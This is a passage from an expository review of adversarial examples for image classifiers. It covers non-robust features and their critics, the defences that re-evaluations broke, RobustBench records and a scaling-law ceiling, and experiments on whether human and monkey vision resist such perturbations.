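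In their experiments, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when the networks trained on a full dataset. They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. A classifier restricted to the pixels most strongly correlated with the label was robust without adversarial training, and adding more weakly correlated pixels made it more accurate but less robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reported a similar pattern across 18 ImageNet models. In the paper's fitted curve, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a model falls by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. This correlation among existing designs doesn't establish that a more accurate model has to be more fragile.

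### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that standard image datasets contain many such brittle patterns. They defined a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

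E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

and γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change:

E[min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0. In the earlier example, an attack reduces the usefulness of the first number from 0.9 to 0.79 and that of each weak feature from 0.054 to −0.054, so the weak features now predict the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful, whether or not they are robust.

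A non-robust feature can be strongly predictive on its own. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed pairs of bell-shaped clusters, in which a feature can be brittle because it varies on a small scale. Suppose each example consists of two numbers. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Either number alone gives 97.7% accuracy. The best combination gives the second number ten times the weight of the first and reaches 99.8%, but an adversarial change of 0.2 in ℓ2 norm reduces this to just under half. Under the same attack, a classifier that uses only the first number is still 94.5% accurate. The vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance, since a change of 0.1 is large relative to how much the second number varies but small in the attacker's norm.

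### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only such features predicted the assigned label. They started with an ordinary network and the CIFAR-10 training pictures. For each picture, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation (ℓ2 size at most 0.5) that made the network classify the picture as that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the result looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

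In one version, they chose each picture's target class at random. In the other, they gave every picture of a class the same wrong target, so all cats were labeled "deer" and all deer were labeled "dog". The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test pictures. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
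|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

This result surprised people because nothing visible in the training set could have taught the network the correct labels. The fixed-label version was even misleading, because it labeled pictures of deer "dog". A network that learned from what people can see would have called every deer in the test set a "dog" and scored close to zero. Instead, the new network often labeled deer correctly, even though every training picture labeled "deer" had shown a cat. The perturbations must have carried patterns that also occur in real photographs of deer. If they had only exploited accidental flaws in the first network, a second network would have learned nothing from them about real deer.

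In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training picture, they took another picture at random, altered it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same internal features for both, and gave it the training picture's label. Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a network with good accuracy on unmodified pictures and some robustness, although it had never trained on an attacked picture. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

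### From useful features to unavoidable vulnerability

The relabelling experiment showed that useful non-robust features exist in these datasets and that ordinary networks learn them, even when visible features are available. This supports the training claim and gives a reason for it. Training that rewards only accuracy encourages networks to use any feature that improves accuracy, so vulnerability will persist until something in the training discourages the use of non-robust features.

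The experiment shows only that non-robust features are sufficient for fairly good accuracy. For vulnerability to be unavoidable, every accurate model would have to depend on them. Ilyas and colleagues described a similar artificial task in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They concluded that robustness requires building human preferences about features into training, which assumes that this is possible.

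Adversarial training partly discourages networks from relying on non-robust features. It trains them on attacked pictures, and because an attacker can make a non-robust feature point to the wrong class, relying on it increases the error. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are most sensitive to pixels that follow edges and other visible structure, whereas in ordinary networks the most sensitive pixels look like noise. When the researchers allowed very large perturbations, attacks on the robust networks often produced pictures that people could take for the target class.

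### Attacks that contain no useful features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper. One of these, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), examined the random-label version of the experiment. A perturbation towards "deer" may also slightly strengthen visible deer-like features. Since the random labels are otherwise unrelated to the pictures, a network could learn from this faint trace. Goh trained a linear classifier using only provably robust features. After training on the random-label set, it scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so visible features may explain a good part of the 63.3% accuracy originally reported for that set. After training on the fixed-label set, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. The fixed-label result is therefore the stronger evidence, even though the accuracy originally reported for it was lower.

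Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), exposed a gap in the definitions. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as both useful and non-robust, although the fragile part does not help predict the label. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that such mixtures could not explain the fixed-label result. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so the new network would associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on the test set.

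In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that contain almost no useful features. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still classified the image correctly. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for a standard attack. But they made a newly trained network give the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

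Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The network trained on standard perturbations classified 23.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 2.5% for the network trained on his. The second network had learned the visible but misleading rule, and gave the wrong label that matched this rule 75.9% of the time. An attacker can therefore fool a network almost every time without using anything that helps to classify new pictures.

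He also described a task with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can tell the two apart under any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.9. When Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted nearly all the labels, a change of 0.01 could alter its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping the training after a single pass through the data left the same network robust. The fragility came from memorizing wrong labels, which fits the mechanism behind Bubeck and Sellke's law.

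Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They argued that fixing such bugs would still leave the vulnerability that comes from features. Removing every non-robust feature would likewise leave the vulnerability that comes from bugs.

### Whether the features are really separate

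The wrong-label experiment suggests that a picture contains two separate signals, one for people and one for networks. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed instead, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, that non-robust features are often small parts of visible ones. For example, the texture of a dog's nose may predict "dog" and be easy for an attacker to alter, although the nose is also part of what a person recognizes.

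They tested this by training networks on attacked pictures with new labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then tested the networks on pictures altered so that only the features of an adversarially trained network were useful. If the two signals were independent, the networks should have scored no better than chance. With random labels, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 versions was 21% to 23%, but the leakage that Goh found could explain part of that. With fixed wrong labels, it was 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. On pictures from nine groups of ImageNet classes, the fixed-label networks scored 22% to 24%, about twice chance.

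The fixed labels push visible features towards the wrong answer, so Springer and colleagues treated these figures as a lower bound on the overlap. On that reading, the evidence for overlap is fairly good on the ImageNet pictures and weak on CIFAR-10. Overlap would make non-robust features less mysterious but harder to remove, because a network that ignored them would lose some of the detail that makes up visible features.

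Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful only to networks that learn from labels. They tested three methods that learn from pictures alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognize altered versions of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They trained each method on pictures that contained either the robust or the non-robust features of a network trained with labels. They then trained a linear classifier on top of each resulting network and compared its accuracy with the accuracy the same method achieved with the original photographs.

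On CIFAR-10, the robust features preserved at least 79% of the original accuracy with every method. The non-robust features preserved only 31% in the worst case, and the gap was wider on TinyImageNet. Li and colleagues called the non-robust features shortcuts specific to one method of learning. That seems to describe their limited use accurately, but it doesn't refute the original finding. The features do predict labels on new photographs, and most image classifiers learn from labels.

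### Sorting attacks into features and bugs

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. They trained four more copies of each network they attacked, from different random starting points. For every successful attack, they scored how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output. A score near 1 means the output changed as much as it does between two ordinary pictures from the two classes. A score near 0 means it barely changed, which suggests a bug in the attacked network. The table covers networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counts scores below 0.1 as bugs.

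| Training | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The smallest perturbations mostly exploit bugs, and larger ones mostly change features. The shares depend on the cutoff, and with a cutoff of 0.01 the figure in the first row falls from 64.3% to 23.1%. The distinction has some independent support. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked pictures, standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while examples built by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label 86% of the time.

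Adversarial training helped with both weaknesses, while sharpness-aware minimization helped only with bugs. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights that still give a low error after being changed slightly. Against perturbations of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of bugs fell to 27.8%. But the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.013. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051, about four times as much, though a large enough perturbation can still change the features.

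Their work also weakens the evidence from the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training pictures. In a replication, ordinary training on such pictures gave 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. Li and colleagues had also found little robustness under stronger attacks, and concluded that part of the problem must lie in the models rather than the data. Crawford and colleagues found that most of the successful attacks at 8/255 changed features. They suggested that the new network had built non-robust features out of the supposedly robust pictures, which is plausible if robust and non-robust features overlap, as Springer and colleagues proposed. Under either explanation, editing the training pictures does not replace adversarial training.

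### How much the features explain

Later work has replicated the wrong-label experiment, though often with a smaller effect. With fixed wrong labels on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran, Springer and colleagues, and Crawford and colleagues all got accuracies between 22% and 33%, compared with 43.7% in the original. Non-robust features also seem to account for nearly all the successes of a standard attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 8/255.

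The scores of Crawford and colleagues don't show that non-robust features account for nearly all of the vulnerability. They describe only the perturbations that a gradient attack finds, and such an attack changes the input in whatever way raises the error fastest. At the same perturbation budget, Nakkiran's attacks fooled an ordinary network almost every time without relying on useful features. Non-robust features are therefore sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary, and nobody has measured how vulnerable an otherwise ordinary network would be without them.

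Non-robust features better explain transfer. If two networks learn the same brittle pattern, changing it should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label pictures made with one network. When the designs were trained in the ordinary way instead, that network's adversarial examples most often fooled the ones that had learned most from these pictures. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they hardly transferred and taught a new network almost nothing about real photographs. The scores from Crawford and colleagues can't further test this explanation, because their definition of a feature already depends on transfer between copies.

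However, Springer and colleagues found that attacks made against a slightly robust network transferred better than attacks made against an ordinary one, especially when the aim was to produce a particular wrong label. They inferred that different networks are more likely to share features that have some robustness than the most brittle ones.

Transfer also has limits that matter for the existence claim. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Networks trained by the other methods were still vulnerable to direct attacks, so each method seems to produce its own weaknesses. If every accurate model had to use a given non-robust feature, reversing that feature should fool all of them. The poor transfer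 between methods therefore suggests that many of these features depend on how a network learns.

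## A decade of attacks and defences on image classifiers

If no classifier can be robust, every defence should fail against a good enough attack, and most published defences have failed. The clearest record comes from three studies in which researchers attacked a total of 32 defences that had passed their designers' own tests. They defeated or weakened 30.

### Why the original tests misled

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied detectors, which are meant to recognize and reject attacked pictures. They tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, and evaded them all. Five of the detectors made the network no harder to fool, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of attacked MNIST digits when the attacker didn't know it was there. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack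 to fool both the network and the detector, it succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences whose designers claimed, without mathematical proof, that they resisted an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of them gave the attacker useless gradients, for example by rounding pixel values or adding randomness. A gradient attack then fails to find the adversarial examples that still exist, so the network scores well. One of the seven combined coarse rounding with adversarial training, and its designers claimed 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone. They could not reduce the accuracy claimed for the remaining two of the nine, both forms of adversarial training.

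Designers then began to test more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences in 2017 were tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one built for that particular defence. The share rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 of the varied defences they chose from three leading conferences, and most of these added no robustness. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the designers' attacks, but no single one would have worked against all 13.

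Because a weak test produces a higher figure, the most impressive claims in a crowded field are especially likely to come from weak tests.

### Records under a fixed set of attacks

Since 2020 researchers have had a standard test, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. It can't adapt to a particular defence, so RobustBench, the leaderboard built on it, restricts the kinds of defence it accepts. The table lists leading results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Figures up to 2020 come from an early version of the leaderboard. Those for 2024 come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust networks.

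| Year | Network | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 70-layer network with extra data | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| 2024 | 94-layer network with MeanSparse | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The older results for adversarial training held up fairly well under AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack fell from 46% to 44% for the model from Mądry and colleagues, and from 62.5% to 59.5% for the one from Carmon and colleagues. Four other published defences on the early leaderboard scored below 1.5%, as did an ordinary network.

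MeanSparse, the method behind the current record, modifies a network's internal features after training. AutoAttack is not tailored to that modification, so MeanSparse's gain of 1.6 points is less reliable than the gains from adversarial training. Differences of this size can also come from how the test is run. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test pictures and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its figures were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

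In July 2026 the newest network on the leaderboard still dated from 2024, according to Bunzel. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have lost interest in this benchmark.

On ImageNet, the best network in Bunzel's survey has a robust accuracy of 62.1% at the smaller budget of 4/255, and 78.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The 30 ImageNet networks in the survey average 46.7% robust accuracy. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reduced both of the ImageNet defences in their study to 0%, though under different budgets, and noted that adversarial training was difficult on a dataset of that size. The recent ImageNet results come from fewer independent networks than there are entries on the leaderboard. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that seven of the 24 top-ranked networks as of February 2025 were two large networks, smaller versions of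 those two, or models built on their trained weights.

Robust networks still make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks do. The best ordinary networks in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, which puts the most robust networks 5.9 and 12.2 points behind. Robust networks trail ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100, where the most robust network is about 20 points behind a similar ordinary one and has a robust accuracy of only 44.8%. These gaps fit the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues described, but the trade-off is not fixed. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose by 31 points between 2018 and 2024, while the same networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures rose by more than 6.

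### A scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved because researchers had not used enough data and computation. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the networks' loss, an error measure that combines performance on ordinary and attacked test pictures:

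L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. B and E depend on the quality of the generated pictures, and better pictures lower the loss.

The fit implied that the previous record holder, Wang and colleagues' network of 267 million weights, was too large for the computation spent on it and had trained on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million weights on more pictures with the same amount of computation. Its robust accuracy was 71.6%, about a point higher than the old record. They then used more computation and 500 million training samples to reach 73.71%.

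The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The record network took a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extends the trend by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes one family of networks and one training recipe. A different method could have a different ceiling or approach it with much less computation.

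### Pictures that people also misread

To investigate the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked pictures and then the originals. GPT-4, an AI model that can interpret images, also labelled the attacked pictures. Assuming the three people would have got the other 7,371 attacked pictures right, their average accuracy on the full test set was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

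An attacked picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else.

The close match between human accuracy and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. There were only three raters, all from the research team, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people. The raters' accuracy was also 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which implies that they misread roughly one in eight of the originals. Perhaps a third of their errors on the attacked pictures would therefore have occurred without any attack, since CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and some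 are hard to make out.

Even so, the invalid pictures reveal a fault in the benchmark. It uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it counts any label other than the original as wrong, whatever the altered picture now shows. If an attack has turned a horse into what people see as a dog, a network that labels it "dog" has not made a mistake in any useful sense. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites an earlier criticism that AutoAttack can alter pictures significantly and that its results depend on image resolution.

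The finding also weakens the evidence from distances between classes. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 classes were nearly seven times the usual budget apart, yet a change within that budget sometimes alters the class people see.

Invalid pictures explain only a minority of the network's failures. Excluding these pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

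### Nine thousand papers

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote all three re-evaluations, gave a much bleaker assessment in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He told AI alignment researchers that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress" on one small problem. To show how poor the testing still was, he cited a new defence from a leading computer security conference. He cut the defence's accuracy from 92% to 5% by changing a single character in the designers' own attack code.

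He also considered the best work, so that his verdict would not depend on weak papers. Results had improved at a roughly steady rate up to 2020, and he had expected them to reach about 90% by the time of the talk, some four years later, but progress levelled off.

The figures in the table support the claim that progress slowed. The best robust accuracy rose by about 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by about 9 points over the next four years. The total gain can seem very limited, because robust accuracy on a ten-class problem is still far below ordinary accuracy after a great deal of work. It seems larger when compared with what the benchmark may allow. If the most it allows is about 90%, researchers have covered two-thirds of the distance from the 2018 result to that limit.

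Carlini said that any five-year-old could solve the problem, giving the example of a cat that a network labels "guacamole". The comparison works for attacks on ordinary networks, which make changes people can hardly see, but less well for attacks on the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, because adults misread some of those pictures too. Carlini acknowledged that researchers may have made the problem too hard by assuming an attacker who has complete access to the network and can alter every pixel.

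### What repeated failure is evidence for

Inherent vulnerability would explain why so many defences failed, but so would weak testing and poor training methods, and the details of the failures favour these last two. Most of the 30 defences defeated only the particular attacks their designers tried, without making the networks more robust. They would have failed under better tests whether or not a robust classifier exists. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem with the evaluations was "methodological rather than technical", and they did not rule out that some versions of the underlying techniques could help. Because the failures had similar causes, thirty of them provide little more evidence about whether a robust classifier exists than a few would.

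Adversarial training is a better test of that claim, because its results have mostly survived new attacks. The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from 44% to about 75%, through more data, more computation and better use of both. Unless a stronger attack undoes these gains, they are evidence that the data do not limit robust accuracy to well below 75%, though a limit of 80% or 85% would still fit the record.

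The scaling law gives more support to the computation claim. If every further gain required as much extra computation as the formula predicts, high robust accuracy would be unattainable in practice. However, the formula predicts the computation needed by one method. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the old record with 20% less computation by choosing a better balance of network size and data. They concluded that further progress depends on more efficient training algorithms and better network designs, but did not prove that these exist.

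The training claim fits the record best. Ordinary training still gives a robust accuracy of about zero at this budget, and the large, lasting gains have come from training networks on attacked pictures. Those networks still fail on many pictures that people can read. Bartoldson and colleagues examined 2,629 failures and found that 1,902 were on valid pictures, so a faulty benchmark cannot explain those 1,902.

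## Human vision as a counterexample

In the best-known adversarial example, people see a panda both before and after the attack. If their judgments are just as stable under every small change to a photograph, then a robust classifier for photographs already exists, and a theorem that covers every possible classifier cannot explain why neural networks fail.

To put this formally, write g(x) for the label that an attentive person gives to a picture x. Suppose that for almost every photograph x with label y,

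g(x + δ) = y for every permitted change δ

Then g is a classifier with nearly perfect robust accuracy. The theorems from high-dimensional geometry apply to every function from pictures to labels, including g, so any theorem that rules g out must assume something that isn't true of photographs. Even much weaker robustness would be enough to show this. For a class spread evenly over the cube, the theorem guarantees that 99.3% of pictures are misclassified or vulnerable to an ℓ2 change of 1, so people would contradict it if they still labeled just 1% of pictures correctly after every such change.

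Pal and colleagues started from this conflict when they looked for a property of the data that allows robustness. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, compared the argument to researchers' earlier belief that a program could recognize objects because brains do. A brain known to resist a class of adversarial examples would be a similar "existence proof". If brains turned out to be vulnerable, they wrote, researchers should perhaps focus on building systems that stay secure despite containing a non-robust model.

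### Ways the argument could fail

One objection is that people are robust by definition, because human judgement determines the correct label. This is right under the error-region definition, which counts people as a perfect classifier. Elsayed and colleagues replied that an adversarial example has to cause a mistake, which is different from departing from human judgement. Whether a number is prime, for instance, doesn't depend on people's quick judgements. For photographs, they used the label people had given to the unaltered picture, as the corrupted-instance definition does. People can then fail by changing their answer when the picture changes slightly, and experiments can test whether they do.

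A more serious objection is that nobody can run a gradient attack on a brain. Researchers instead attack networks and show the results to people, but many networks also look robust under that kind of test. Nakkiran could fool one network on almost every picture with changes that did not fool ten similar networks, and a person may be like one of those ten. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture may change by up to 8/255, it can take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible changes. Experiments can try only a few of these, while the argument requires that people withstand them all.

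One can also accept that people are robust but deny that this is strong evidence about machines. People learn from years of moving, three-dimensional scenes, and the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones. These differences limit what human vision can show about data, computation and training, but the counterexample still applies to the existence claim, which covers classifiers however they came about.

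### Brief glimpses and guessing games

Elsayed and colleagues tried to find perturbations that affect people. They attacked ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system, and gave some of the networks an extra first layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 of its range, which is eight times the usual limit for ImageNet and large enough to notice. As a control, the researchers flipped some perturbations upside down before adding them, which preserved their strength but made them nearly harmless to networks.

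People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on these controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and estimates the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. Poor picture quality can't explain all of the effect. When Elsayed and colleagues showed pictures that belonged to neither available class, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", participants chose the target class more than half the time.

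People without a time limit generally still gave the original label. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain may make people more robust once they have time to look. Alternatively, they suggested, people may remain highly vulnerable, but to perturbations that attacks on feedforward networks don't find.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to guess its answers. In the first of eight experiments, the pictures were 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. People preferred the network's label to a random alternative 74% of the time (chance was 50%). In another experiment, 89% of participants guessed a network's wrong readings of altered handwritten digits more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*,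 Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disputed the claim that people can decipher such images. They found that agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and pictures, and that it fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of pictures and the available answers.

Neither result counts for or against human robustness, because a person who guesses that a machine read a 4 as a 7 has still seen a 4. Zhou and Firestone drew a similar distinction between a cloud that looks like a dog and one that looks as if it is a dog. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, and suggested that eyes and screens may be too coarse to transmit such faint changes. Such coarseness would still count as robustness for the existence claim, since a classifier can also discard fine differences first, as the rounding step did in the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues.

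### A bias is not a misclassification

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of altered copies of the same photograph. With a photograph of an omelette, for example, one copy might push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked participants to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted copy would have given the same answer to both questions, so distortion alone could not produce the predicted pattern.

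Even at the smallest budget, people chose the copy that the attack predicted slightly more often than chance, 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations. If the perturbation determined some choices and coin tosses determined the rest, these rates would mean that it determined 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's.

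The two figures also measure a bias in forced choices, whereas robust accuracy counts only changes of label. Someone who calls both copies an omelette every time has perfect robust accuracy, but can still favour one copy when forced to say which is more like a cat. People made relatively few errors, even at 16/255, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered pictures. The bias is evidence that people respond to some of the patterns networks use, but not that small perturbations make people misclassify photographs.

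At the larger budget of 32/255, the perturbations had a small effect on people's labels even without a time limit. People who had to tell cats from dogs were wrong on 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of controls. Veerabadran and colleagues thought the perturbations might have partly hidden the details that distinguish the two animals.

### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that contributes to object recognition. They built a network that predicted each site's response, attacked that network, and showed the monkey the resulting pictures for 100 milliseconds each. They then retrained the network on the recorded responses and repeated the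 procedure over six days. Their measure of a site's sensitivity was

s(ε) = E over x of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

where r is the site's response and σ is how much that response normally varies between pictures.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained ones. On average, an ℓ2 change of about 2.5 was enough to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its most preferred. For comparison, changing a single pixel from black to white is an ℓ2 change of 1.73. When the ℓ2 change was limited to 1, people judging whether an altered picture differed from the original were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

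These measurements understate the true sensitivity, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of the brain. Between the second and sixth days, as the model improved, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold. Experiments on human judgement could also understate sensitivity, because their attacks use models not fitted to the viewer at all.

Guo and colleagues described an apparent paradox in which perception seems robust even though single sites are very sensitive. Either perception is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects the errors by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage. The recordings aren't enough to tell which is true, because they measured the responses of individual sites and not what the monkey thought the picture showed. In people, even the sensitivity of neural responses is an open question. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like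 local coding axes* (2025) describes attacks on models fitted to human brain scans, but notes that the effect of such noise on real brain responses is unknown.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested human judgement using adversarially trained networks as stand-ins for human vision. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and then chose among nine kinds of animal. The ℓ2 budget for changing a picture was 30. Random noise of that size does not disturb recognition, and two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart.

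Perturbations made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. When the perturbations were made with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The original answer was always available, so these are real changes of label, but the researchers didn't measure how confident people were.

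The contrast between the two kinds of network strengthens the objection about gradient attacks. People had seemed almost immune at this budget only because the attacks came from the wrong model. Gaziv and colleagues consider their own figures lower bounds because a better model might produce stronger attacks.

However, the budgets in these experiments differ widely. The table converts each one to the largest ℓ2 change it would allow in a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture. The ImageNet benchmark for networks has a budget of 4/255, which allows a change of up to 6.1.

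| Experiment | Budget | Largest ℓ2 change | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 3.0 | Unlimited | 52% of paired choices followed the attack (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | ℓ2, 30 | 30 | 200 ms | About 90% of answers changed |
| Elsayed and colleagues | ℓ∞, 32/255 | 48.7 | 63–71 ms | More errors than on controls |

Gaziv and colleagues therefore allowed changes about five times as large as the benchmark does. Guo and colleagues point out that above an ℓ2 distance of about 20, an attacker can change what people see by pasting another object into the picture. Not every crude change of this size alters what people see, since blending in random pictures of the target animal had no effect in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. But if most viewers call an altered dog a bird, the picture arguably now shows a bird, and only the corrupted-instance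 definition counts their answer as an error.

### Aiming at one viewer

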